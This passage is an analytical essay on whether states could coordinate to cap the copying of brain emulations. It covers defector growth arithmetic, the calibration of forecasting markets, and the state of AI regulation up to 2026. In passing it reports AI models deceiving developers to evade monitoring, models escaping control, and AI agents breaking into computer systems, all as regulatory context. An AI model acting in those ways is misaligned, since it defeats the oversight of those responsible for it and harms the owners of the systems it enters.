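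The number of actors, n, should also include only those able to defect. A state that couldn't build or run ems on a large scale can't usefully defect, even if it wants to. Private firms don't belong in n if a government can reliably police them, but a government that can't may end up hosting a defector without having chosen to. In the first years of ems, scanning a brain might take equipment that only five states possess. Later, when a stolen file and an ordinary data centre are enough, fifty states might be capable, and at p = 1% the chance that all of them refrain falls from 95% to about 61%. A limit that works when ems are new may therefore fail decades later, even if nobody has become more inclined to break it.

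States could try to reduce p. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and his colleagues for environmental treaties under which each country would deposit a large sum in escrow when it signs, and would lose the money if it broke the agreement. Enforcement would then not depend on trusting countries to pay fines afterwards. But a deposit deters a state only if it is worth more than the state expects to gain by defecting. That may be feasible when the gain is a few percent of national income, but no deposit would be large enough if the gain were an economy that doubled every month.

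### Whether one defector is enough

Imagine that a defector starts with a share s of world output and doubles its output every d years, while the rest of the world doubles every D years. After t years the defector has s × 2^(t/d) and the others have (1 − s) × 2^(t/D). The two are equal when

t = log₂((1 − s)/s) / (1/d − 1/D)

If a defector has 0.1% of world output, the rest of the world produces 999 times as much, so the defector needs almost exactly ten more doublings than the rest to reach parity. Slate Star Codex puts the doubling time of today's economy at about fifteen years. With D = 15, the times to parity are roughly as follows.

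| Defector's starting share | Doubles every month | Doubles every year | Doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 months | 11 years | 300 years |
| 1% | 7 months | 7 years | 200 years |
| 10% | 3 months | 3 years | 95 years |

A defector's starting share affects the time to parity much less than its growth rate does. A defector that starts a hundred times larger reaches parity in about a third of the time, while cutting the doubling time from ten years to one month divides the time to parity by about 360. The debate about whether one small country could overturn a global limit should therefore be mostly about how fast that country would grow.

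Hanson thinks an em economy might double every year, month, week or even day. Part of his case, which Slate Star Codex quotes, is that a machine shop today can produce machines equivalent to its own in about one to three months. Labour now limits such growth, and copying ems would remove that limit. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. At that rate, a defector would double every seven and a half years and need about 150 years to get from 0.1% to parity. So the two economists differ by a factor of nearly 200 on how long the defector in the weakest-link argument would need, even if they agree on how willing anyone is to defect.

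How much the others can do before parity depends on when they become alarmed. A defector that starts at 0.1% of world output and doubles monthly spends almost seven of its ten months below a tenth. If governments react only when it reaches a tenth, they have about three months left to agree on a response and carry it out. With a doubling time of ten years, they would have 95 years. If they instead notice immediately but need two years to act, they can act before parity as long as the defector's doubling time is longer than about two and a half months.

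The calculation has several weaknesses, which don't all bias the result in the same direction. To reach parity in ten months, the defector has to multiply its output about a thousandfold. A state that began with 0.1% of the world's electricity would need about as much as the rest of the world combined, unless its ems became far more efficient. It would probably run out of land, power or metals at home and have to expand abroad, where other states could obstruct it. The slow case is odd because the rest of the world would double about twenty times over 300 years and become a million times richer. Assadi points out that growth in income per person must stop if there is any limit to the wealth people can get from fixed resources, and growth might well reach such a limit before the defector caught up.

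A defector could become too strong to stop long before its output matched everyone else's combined. By Assadi's figures, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% with the industrial revolution, and that was enough to turn a marginal country into a leading one. A modeller who cares mainly about wages should count workers rather than output, because ems could make up most of the world's accountants while their home state still produced a small part of the world's output.

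### Stopping a defector or shutting it out

Other states can't respond to a defection until they detect it, and inspection is harder than it sounds. Assadi illustrates this with a 2015 programming contest, in which the Underhanded C Contest and the Nuclear Threat Initiative asked entrants to write software for a disarmament inspection. The software would compare an object with a real warhead and output only "yes" or "no", so that inspectors learned no secrets. The winning program looked harmless but would output "yes" for an object containing very little fissile material. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads, and a similar trick might hide ems from a program that counts them. Assadi notes that the trick may not have worked in a programming language designed for formal proofs, so inspection is difficult but may still be possible.

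Once the others know about the defection, they could use **force**. A coalition 999 times as large as the defector would normally win a war, but nuclear weapons can make up for a great difference in size. Assadi observes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. He suggests that a group with 5% of world output might have considerable leverage over one with 95%.

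Future weapons could change this in either direction. If the coalition alone learned to block nuclear missiles, it could attack a nuclear-armed defector at much lower risk, but it would lose its best threat if the defector learned first. Timing is also a problem, because the defector is easiest to defeat when it has just begun, which is when governments have the least evidence that it is dangerous. A war over a few thousand illegal ems would be hard to justify.

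**Exclusion** from trade and supplies is less drastic. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use civilian nuclear power, but withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking nuclear weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This pressures only states that want the help, and it did not stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons.

Exclusion could still be worthwhile even if it only slowed the defector down. If other states refused to sell it chips, and having to build its own factories raised its doubling time from one month to one year, a defector starting from 0.1% would need eleven years to reach parity instead of ten months. That might give a coalition time to agree on something stronger. Exclusion looks fairly promising for an em economy, because a defector that doubles its population every month must also double its hardware every month, and few countries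 could do that alone. It would barely slow a defector that already made its own chips and generated its own power.

Refusing to *buy* from the defector protects wages more directly. If customers elsewhere can't hire its ems, those ems can't undercut workers abroad, however many there are. But this is hard to enforce, because accounts, software and advice can be delivered over networks, and the buyer may not be able to tell whether a legal or an illegal em did the work.

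The remaining possibility is a **defensive advantage**, in which those who refrain can protect themselves without stopping the defector. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. The farmers who displaced foragers on the major continents long lacked ships that could reach the most isolated islands. Hunter-gatherers there could keep a way of life that would have lost in open competition, without anyone having to persuade the farmers to hold back.

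The sea provided this protection until ships improved. Assadi considers whether space might offer more lasting protection, since distance may favour defenders and the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. That will take tens of billions of years, and until then a group would have to hold its own against competitors. Some writers have suggested that a group could compete hard until it was safe and only then live as it wanted. Assadi leaves open whether people would tolerate so long a wait.

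A defensive advantage also protects the defector. If no state can successfully invade another, a state that limits copying is safe from its neighbour's enormous em economy but can't shut it down. Restraint would survive in some places and not in others, so the modeller would have to report two wages, perhaps $20 an hour in one state and $1 in the next. This outcome falls short of full coordination, but it also conflicts with the weakest-link argument.

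### When restraint is as strong as its weakest link

Economists use "weakest-link" in a narrower sense. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes different ways that individual contributions can combine into a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Suppose three neighbours each build part of a sea wall, and the parts are three metres, three metres and one metre high. The sea comes in over the lowest part, so the wall protects all of them only up to one metre. This is the weakest-link rule, under which the group gets the *minimum* of the contributions. If the neighbours were paying into a shared fund, the group would get the *sum*. If they were each searching for a cure for the same disease, the group would get the *maximum*, because one success would be enough. Hirshleifer calls this last rule "best-shot".

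All three occur in the em case. Keeping the file of a scanned brain secret follows the weakest-link rule, since one careless holder can release it to everybody. Stopping a defector by force is closer to best-shot, because one sufficiently strong state could do it alone. The wage of em accountants depends on the total number for hire, so a state that breaks the cap and adds 1% to the world's supply lowers the wage slightly rather than sending it to $1.

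The effect of a cap on copying initially depends on how much everyone copies in total. One defector can undo the cap only by growing until it supplies a large part of the market, and only if the others keep buying. Anyone who calls the cap a weakest-link problem is therefore assuming that the defector's advantage compounds and that nobody can contain it. The label fits much better for a technology that does its harm at once, such as an engineered disease that one laboratory could release.

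Hirshleifer's results are also less gloomy than the phrase suggests. He found that groups tend to provide too little of a public good, but that the shortfall is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and larger under best-shot. People are tempted to contribute less when their neighbours can make up the difference, which the neighbours can't do if the sea will come in over any low section of the wall. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with volunteers who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly supported the theory.

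We can apply this to containment, with some caution. If five states make advanced chips and any one of them could supply a defector, an embargo follows the weakest-link rule. Each state has a reason to take part because it can't leave the work to the others. With a military strike, by contrast, every strong state would prefer another to bear the burden. But the weakest-link argument assumes that every state wants the embargo to work, just as the neighbours behind the sea wall all want to stay dry. A chip-making state might profit more from selling to the defector than it would lose from the end of the cap, and the more widely motives vary, the likelier it is that such a state exists.

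The weakest-link argument has a similar tension. Breaking the cap is tempting because an illegal em accountant is worth $19 an hour to its owner as long as everyone else keeps the cap. If one breach led every other state to start copying, the wage would fall towards $1 and the profit would disappear. A government that believed the weakest-link argument, and expected its rivals to follow within a month or two, would have little reason to go first. It would have more reason if it expected a long head start. If its em population doubled every month, a six-month lead would give it 64 times as many ems as it began with before any other state had made an extra copy.

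## Testing the claim that forecasters underrate regulation

The weakest-link argument assumes that nearly every state already limits em copying. Many stories about radical technology include no such limits, because their writers expect governments to barely react. If writers are habitually wrong about this, a modeller who starts from competition may be making the same mistake.

### Barnett's case for expecting regulation

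Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, made this criticism in November 2023. He argued that stories about AI disasters often assume an "inattentive humanity", which either fails to see the danger until too late or does little about it. By then President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit, and many leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Governments and scientists had done this while AI had caused hardly any harm and had only a tiny effect on the economy. Barnett inferred that governments would do much more once AI became powerful, and that substantial regulation was likely by default.

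His reasons were that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that they don't want to be killed, and that AI would improve visibly over years. The argument depends most on gradual improvement. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement whose program becomes able to rewrite itself. He expected the events that followed to take weeks or hours, which is too fast for any legislature to respond. If dangerous behaviour appears in weaker systems first, researchers can demonstrate it while lawmakers still have time to act.

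One of Barnett's examples was a 2022 story by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn about the next few decades. In it, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets the news as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who studies how people think about risk, replied that this was implausible. He said people understand oil spills and don't expect each one to lead to something worse, whereas a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them. In 2016, Schubert had argued more generally that it's easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will try to stop it, and that forecasters often phrase warnings as predictions.

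This seriously challenges a competitive model of ems, which assumes that voters do nothing effective about losing their wages. Governments already tightly control nuclear power and human cloning, and in 2020 they ordered much of the world's population to stay at home at short notice. Mass unemployment would be harder to overlook than anything AI had done by 2023.

Barnett didn't expect the rules to be especially good. He worried that legislators would act hastily, as he thought the US Congress did in 1998 when it banned bypassing copy protection even for lawful purposes. But he made a testable forecast, giving a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, a regulator might require developers to test a model in a simulation or use a separate model as a lie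 detector.

### Whether forecasters expect too much change

Barnett's supporters might compare the mistake he describes with a general failure to account for **status-quo inertia**, the tendency of existing arrangements to last longer than people expect. If forecasters usually expect too much change, futurists may do the same when they imagine that societies with many regulators will leave their most important industry unregulated. We can check part of this argument because several forecasting sites record both probabilities and outcomes.

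Even if most questions resolve "no", that isn't enough to show that forecasters are biased. In an online comment, Dubrawski quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the forecasting site Metaculus, who estimated that about 30% of its yes-or-no questions had historically resolved "yes". If forecasters gave those questions an average probability of 30%, they were right on average. They expected too many events only if their average was higher, say 40%. The share also varies over time. By Aguirre's rough count, it rose to 54% over a few months of the pandemic.

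The most direct evidence of a lean towards "yes" comes from Manifold, a prediction market site where people bet with play money. According to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis, about 36% of Manifold's markets resolved "yes". Traders' probabilities were on average about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened, 6 points too high halfway through, and 1 point too high three days before the end.

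Some of this probably has nothing to do with politics. The sample includes 6,082 markets about people's New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved "yes", and the analysis suggests that they account for a good part of the gap. The analysis also left out markets that lasted less than a week, though traders couldn't have known in advance which ones would end that soon. Suppose traders bet on whether a minister will resign by December. If she resigns on the third day, the market resolves "yes" and drops out of the sample, but if she stays, it runs for months and remains. Removing quick "yes" results would make traders look as if they overestimate the chance of change. When a commenter pointed out this problem, the author agreed and planned to withdraw the post.

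Real-money markets suggest a different error. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts at two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Each contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. Le found that prices in political markets stay too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it ends corresponds to a probability of about 83%, and one priced at 30 cents to about 17%. Traders therefore overrate unlikely political events and underrate likely ones, rather than showing a general bias towards change.

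Smaller samples don't settle the question. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) covered only the first 48 questions to resolve. The better forecasters did well on unlikely events but overrated likely ones, the opposite of Le's result. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) looked at 178 Polymarket contracts. Of the 33 that traded between 20 and 30 cents, only 12% resolved "yes", about half what the prices implied. But that was the largest gap among ten price bands, and the paper describes 178 contracts as too few to establish a bias.

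Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project showed that well-organised teams of political forecasters can be accurate about how often they are right. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which he co-wrote, uses forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2013. For detecting a bias that the forecasters share, the number of events matters more than the number of people. If the events are independent and each has a 30% chance of happening, the standard error of the share that happen is about 3.6 percentage points, so a bias of less than about seven points would be hard to detect. The paper also studies over- and underconfidence, meaning probabilities that are too far from 50% or too near it. A forecaster could make either mistake without expecting too much change.

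*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* considered 16 numerical questions about how fast or how safely AI was developing. Eight came out faster or less safe than Metaculus predicted, and eight slower or safer. Of another 30 events that forecasters thought less than 25% likely, three happened. Metaculus later reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its yes-or-no AI questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a perfect forecaster would get 0 and someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25. Metaculus did better than always answering 50%, but you can't tell from the score whether its forecasters tended to overestimate or underestimate change.

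Counting "yes" answers is also an unreliable way to measure status-quo inertia, because a change can mean "yes" or "no" depending on how the question is worded. If the US passed an AI law this year, the answer to "Will the US pass an AI law this year?" would be "yes", but the answer to "Will the US still have no AI law at the end of the year?" would be "no". To measure inertia, someone would have to sort the questions by which answer means a change. The available figures only weakly support the idea that forecasters overrate change in general, and hardly support the narrower claim that they underrate regulation.

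### When inertia works against regulation

Even if forecasters expect too much change, that favors regulation only where it already exists. A country that bans human cloning can keep its ban by doing nothing, but a cap on em copying would be a change, so inertia would make it less likely.

Some existing laws might apply to ems. If scanning destroyed the brain, for example, laws on homicide and medical research could delay the first ems. These laws would have little effect on wages once somebody had the scan file, because they cover what happens to the person being scanned, not how many copies run afterwards.

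The recent history of American AI law includes inertia of both kinds. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a moratorium that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. As LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, so states kept the power they already had. Federal bills stalled too. Senators promised in November 2024 to pass AI bills within weeks, according to Mintz's *Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams* (2024). By the end of 2025, Congress hadn't passed a law that substantively regulated AI development. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

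A bill has to survive so many steps that even a popular one is likely to fail. A bill with an 80% chance of passing each of five steps (a committee vote, a floor vote in each chamber, an agreed final text and a president's signature) has only a 33% chance of becoming law. The Metaculus analysis suggests a similar reason why forecasters overrate likely events: they overlook some of the many ways such an event can fail to happen.

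An executive order avoids most of those steps, but the next president can revoke it just as easily. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which Barnett had cited as a clear sign that society would take AI risk seriously.

The effect of inertia also depends on how far ahead the model looks. If a law has a 3% chance of passing in any given year, a forecaster should bet against it this year and next, but the chance that it passes within a century is 95%. According to LawAI, American homes first got electricity in the 1880s, states began to take over its regulation from cities in 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate sales in 1935. That is extremely slow for a Manifold trader but fast enough to matter in a model of the year 2200. If the em economy doubled every month, however, a legislative response that took fifty years would come too late to help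 anyone living on wages.

Someone modelling ems also assumes the largest change, brain emulation, and tries to predict how institutions will respond to it. Forecasters may well be too quick to predict brain emulation, but a general tendency to overrate new technology is not evidence about how institutions would respond.

### How the forecast has done so far

Anyone who expected Biden's order to lead quickly to binding federal rules was wrong. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* expected Trump to restore some of the order after revoking it. In May 2026, when the White House was studying a system for vetting new models, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of a binding federal safety requirement that year at 26%. One trader had just raised an estimate from 12% to 45% because of the news. But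 the order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and that the order rules out using the scheme to require licences.

Other governments did more. California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have also passed AI safety laws. The European Union gained the power to enforce its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, although it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses. In September, leading American AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is also voluntary.

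Barnett was right about attention. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the same elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. After several incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, members of both parties proposed liability for such break-ins. This is much closer to what Schubert expected than to Hobbhahn's story, in which people forget.

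Attention hasn't yet produced a federal law on the safety of advanced models. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress and a president who still opposed regulation. The Democrats have since won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so they would need many Republicans. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

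Barnett's own forecast runs until the end of 2034, and about three of its eleven years have passed. A forecaster might have started at 75%, the middle of his range, and thought the rule equally likely to arrive in each year that began without it. She would have given a nearly 70% chance of no such rule by now, and its absence should lower her forecast to about 64%. A starting forecast of 60% would fall to 49%, and one of 90% would fall to 81%. Barnett expects rules to get stricter as AI improves, so he presumably puts more of the probability in later years and should lower his forecast by less.

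The forecast may already have come true. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists among its "critical safety incidents" a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. Developers must report such incidents, but this is a weaker requirement than having to look for deception. On Manifold, Barnett's question about deception rules was still open in February 2026, more than four months after California enacted the law, and traders gave it an 82% chance.

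That price appears on the page for Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which asked whether the country would outlaw the release of models with dangerous capabilities and resolved "no". The same page shows an 82% chance that the US will have testing requirements for the most advanced ("frontier") models by 2028. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) records that forecasters there gave only a 35% chance, in August 2025, to mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029. The wording and dates differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

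We could correct these prices for the bias Le found. His figure for political contracts more than a month from settlement would raise Barnett's 82% to about 93% and lower the 26% for a federal requirement in 2026 to about 14%. Neither corrected number is very reliable, because Le's contracts involve real money and much shorter periods. The correction also moves probabilities away from 50% in whichever direction they already lean, so it can't show that forecasters underrate regulation in general.

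Very few forecasts about AI law have resolved, and those few aren't independent, because they mostly depend on the same president and Congress. One of them barely tests the claim, because it was made when the outcome was nearly certain. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the crowd's final forecast before the question closed gave a 1% chance of a substantive AI law before 2026, and none passed.

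### Disclosure, audits and limits on release

For a model of competition, what a rule requires matters more than whether a legislature has passed one. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53* lists duties to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and release transparency reports. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that complies can still build and sell models as powerful as it likes. At the end of 2025, LawAI judged that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers.

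New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. This ban would have restrained competition directly, at least for the riskiest models. But New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill before signing it, and MultiState (2025) expected that this might bring the two states' laws closer together. The final version did move closer to California's law.

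Several federal proposals would go further than SB 53. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. The American AI Security Act would send new models to the National Security Agency for review. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would temporarily halt the most advanced work. Anthropic, an AI developer, has also drafted a bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

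| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Publish safety plans and risk assessments; report incidents | None |
| Trump's June order | In force | None; early access is voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Audits, safety assessments and incident reports | Emergency order if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
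| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft | Testing, outside evaluation and incident reports | A federal judge may halt a model if the Commerce Department asks |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Give the NSA access before release | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Ban on releasing superintelligence |

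Even the bills that would let the government stop a model mostly set tight limits on that power. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend that by another 30, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. These rules would remove or delay particular products and leave companies free to compete with the rest.

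Safety rules such as disclosure duties and pre-release reviews wouldn't limit the number of copies of an em, so wages would still fall. Barnett's forecast could therefore come true in full without making subsistence wages any less likely.

The data centre measures are an exception. They limit what companies can build locally, and voters passed them while Congress was still debating model safety. Such opposition could slow the growth of an em economy, much as Caplan expects zoning to do, without capping the number of ems worldwide.

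### Whether futurists share a low opinion of government

Barnett's criticism raises the possibility that people who write about radical futures are unusually pessimistic about government. If they are, ten futurists who all assume competition provide much less evidence for it than ten people who reached that view independently. Some participants in the debate over his argument blamed this pessimism on a libertarian streak in the early AI safety community around San Francisco. One of them admitted to relying on social experience and intuition.

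More systematic evidence is hard to find. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk and doesn't represent the values of most human beings. Their criticism mainly concerns which outcomes researchers care about and how they define the risks. Someone with very unusual values could still predict well what a parliament will do. A better test would be to give futurists and political scientists the same questions about new laws, each with a set date, and compare both groups' forecasts with what happens.

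The claim also has counterexamples among forecasters who pay close attention to AI. Barnett writes about radical futures and expects extensive regulation, and Manifold's traders put his forecast near the top of his range.

Selection through writers' choice of topic may matter more. A writer who thought governments would prevent the mass copying of ems would have little reason to spend years working out what a society of billions of ems would be like. Someone who thought such a society had a modest chance of arising might find it worth the effort, as Hanson did when he aimed to describe at least 10% of futures. Most detailed models of em societies could therefore assume competition even if most of their authors, and nearly everyone who decided against writing one, thought coordination was more likely.

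## Judging whether national rules can hold without a global agreement

Even if Barnett is right that legislatures will regulate radical technology more heavily than futurists expect, each law applies only within its own country, so a worldwide cap on em copying would need one in nearly every country. Countries could coordinate these laws through a treaty, but they often end up with similar rules without signing one. If that happened with ems, matching national rules could create a coordination regime, and a modeller who looked only at the prospects for a treaty would miss that possibility.

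### How countries come to copy each other's rules

Hanson has made a good case that national rules can hold without a global agreement. In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he considers the claim that American regulators killed nuclear power and held back aircraft. But there are dozens of other countries, and if countries compete, one country's refusal to use a technology should make the others keener to try it. Most of them refused too.

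Hanson grants that nuclear power may be a special case. It is close to weapons technology, so the major powers had a reason to press other countries about it, and few countries could build it on the necessary scale. But he sees the same pattern elsewhere. Nearly every country copied the American system of government control over radio spectrum, although the United States had begun with something closer to private property. Many people expected China to permit human cloning when others banned it, and it didn't. In early 2020, health authorities were planning to treat the new coronavirus like earlier ones until, on Hanson's account, elites around the world talked it over and decided otherwise. Most countries then adopted lockdowns and masks. Hanson also complained that every country had rejected challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose. (Britain began one the following year.)

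Hanson's explanation is that national elites have merged into a world elite, whose members talk until they agree and then expect authorities everywhere to comply. Regulators are fairly safe if they do what other regulators do, but will get far more of the blame if they deviate and something goes wrong. He compares this to a band of foragers, who would gossip about a problem until they reached a consensus and then all go along with it, because anyone who didn't would lose status.

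Assadi thinks countries have arguably been converging since the end of the Cold War, through official institutions, activist networks and informal policy discussion. He points to the similar rules on human cloning in very different jurisdictions. He also cites Hanson's suggestion that the merging of elites might eventually produce a kind of world government.

Fear of blame can keep a national ban in place without a treaty or the threat of sanctions. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to permit a practice that every other country bans. She would gain one point of approval for each 1% increase in national income that voters can see. There is a 10% chance of an accident, and she would lose 20 points for it if hers were the only country to permit the practice. Her expected loss is 2 points, so she keeps the ban unless the visible gain is above 2%.

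Now suppose half the other countries permit the practice, so the minister would lose only 10 points after an accident. A visible gain above 1% is then enough for her to permit it too. If the gain is 1.5%, no minister will be the first to permit the practice, but all of them would if half the other countries already did. Restraint of this kind can last a long time and then disappear almost everywhere at once. This fits Hanson's observation that policy now varies far more across time than across space.

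Hanson rejects the idea that regulators agree because they have all found the best policy, since many of the rules seem to him obviously wrong and regulators have changed their minds together without strong new evidence. Another explanation for the agreement on aircraft and radio is that countries benefit from having the same rules, because airlines want planes that can land abroad and radio signals cross borders. Assadi gives a similar example from the internet, where networks use a common protocol to route traffic even though no central authority can force them to. A cap on em copying is different because a state that ignored it would profit, whereas a network that ignored the protocol would mainly hurt itself. Cloning is therefore a better precedent for ems than aviation, since a country could have permitted cloning without cutting itself off from anything.

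In a note added to the post, Hanson credits John Nye with the further point that the few nations able to pursue a technology in its early years set the first rules. When other nations become capable, their cautious regulators may be shy about defying a widely adopted standard. So if five states had the equipment to make ems and all of them capped copying, the cap might spread to the fifty that became capable later. But regulators would probably be just as willing to copy a permissive standard, so imitation doesn't explain why the shared rules would be strict.

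### Why the rules tend to get stricter

Hanson tries to explain the strictness separately. In *Explaining Regulation*, an Overcoming Bias post from the pandemic, he argues that elites respond to failures they can see and seldom look for missed opportunities. They call for more oversight when a reactor leaks, but almost none of them call for less after twenty years without a leak. They also punish private firms for mistakes without rewarding them for successes, while forgiving officials who followed elite advice. Firms may therefore prefer to let officials decide, even if the officials make worse decisions.

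The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* quotes Hanson's term "regulation ratchet". If accidents tighten the rules and safe years never loosen them, the rules can only get stricter. The Incidental Economist accepts this logic but says the ratchet does not hold in reality. Rules do sometimes loosen, as when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI without a long period of safety first. The ratchet is better understood as a tendency that elections and lobbying can overcome.

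Hanson's *why excess regulation*, an Overcoming Bias post of June 2026, proposes a reason why competition between countries hasn't removed rules that hold them back. In his account, societies that could coordinate on a large scale did better in war, which favoured central governments strong enough to tax and conscript. Governments then found that people supported wars more readily if they shared a national culture, and people who felt part of one community began using the government to regulate each other. Hanson therefore regards excess regulation as a side effect of institutions that competition selected for other reasons.

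If he is right, a country can keep costly rules for centuries, because the state that imposes them also provides an army and a legal system worth more than the rules cost. This matters for the choice of baseline because even strong competition between states would not eliminate every disadvantageous practice, though it would limit how disadvantageous a practice can be. A rule that costs 2% of income may survive in a well-run state, but one that leaves the state a tenth as rich as its neighbour probably won't.

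### Nuclear weapons as the precedent

That limit is central to the opposing case. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI that can replace human workers would cause explosive growth, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Regulation is one of the nine objections it assesses. It uses the control of nuclear weapons, rather than the rules on nuclear power, as a precedent for governing AI. States coordinate on nuclear arms, but imperfectly, and some have acquired them anyway.

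Their reason is how much a country could gain. If software can do a worker's job, an economy can add labour by investing, much as it adds machines. In one of their simpler models, a digital worker costs about $15,000 and technology doesn't improve at all, yet output still grows by more than 30% a year if the economy invests at least a fifth of it. They call this a toy model, and a higher estimate of the computing a human brain requires would make explosive growth unlikely at the prices they used. If the model is roughly right, a country that grew by 30% a year for ten years would end up about ten times as rich as one that started level and grew by 3%. AI might also bring an overwhelming military advantage, which nuclear power stations don't.

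In the invented example, the minister would give in when the visible gain passed 2% of national income. A country growing by 30% a year would pull that far ahead of hers in about a month.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the industrial revolution as a historical comparison. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its new technologies from spreading. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints, and by the 1840s the English regarded the bans as futile and repealed them.

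The comparison is less close than it looks, because England wanted to use the machines itself and keep them from other countries that badly wanted them. The episode shows how hard it is to deny a country a profitable technology, but not whether countries that all disapprove of a technology can keep refusing it. It still counts against a cap, because if one state began copying ems and other governments wanted to do the same, they could presumably smuggle a file more easily than a spinning machine.

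Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that enforcement would get harder with time. Training an advanced AI system now takes so much hardware that a regulator could find it, and they accept that this makes regulation more plausible than it seemed a decade earlier. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Erdil and Besiroglu cite one estimate that the computation required halves every 16 months and another that it halves every 9 months. They also cite an estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years. If these trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350,000 in ten years on the slower estimate and about $6,000 on the faster one. The estimates are uncertain and the trends may slow down well before then, but regulators who now have to monitor a few dozen companies might eventually have to monitor anyone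 with a good salary.

They don't expect the cost of training AI to stop falling while AI is still practical to regulate. A human brain learns what it knows with little energy and comparatively little data, so AI could in principle reach human-level performance with as little of both. Policing AI would then be like tracking every child born in the world. Ems, or emulated human brains, would raise this problem early, because once somebody has a working scan, no further training is needed.

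Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They think rules might delay the effects of AI but see no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades. But they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

This verdict applies fairly directly to em wages, because growth in their models comes largely from adding digital workers, which a strict cap on copies would prevent. A looser cap might allow explosive growth and still keep ems above subsistence wages. If states let the number of ems rise by half every year, for example, wages could stay above the cost of hardware as long as employers wanted even more ems than the cap allowed.

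### What a country gives up and whether it can tell

Hanson's examples and those of Erdil and Besiroglu aren't really in conflict, because they involve very different sacrifices.

| Practice | What a country loses by refusing it | How visible the loss is | What countries have done |
|---|---|---|---|
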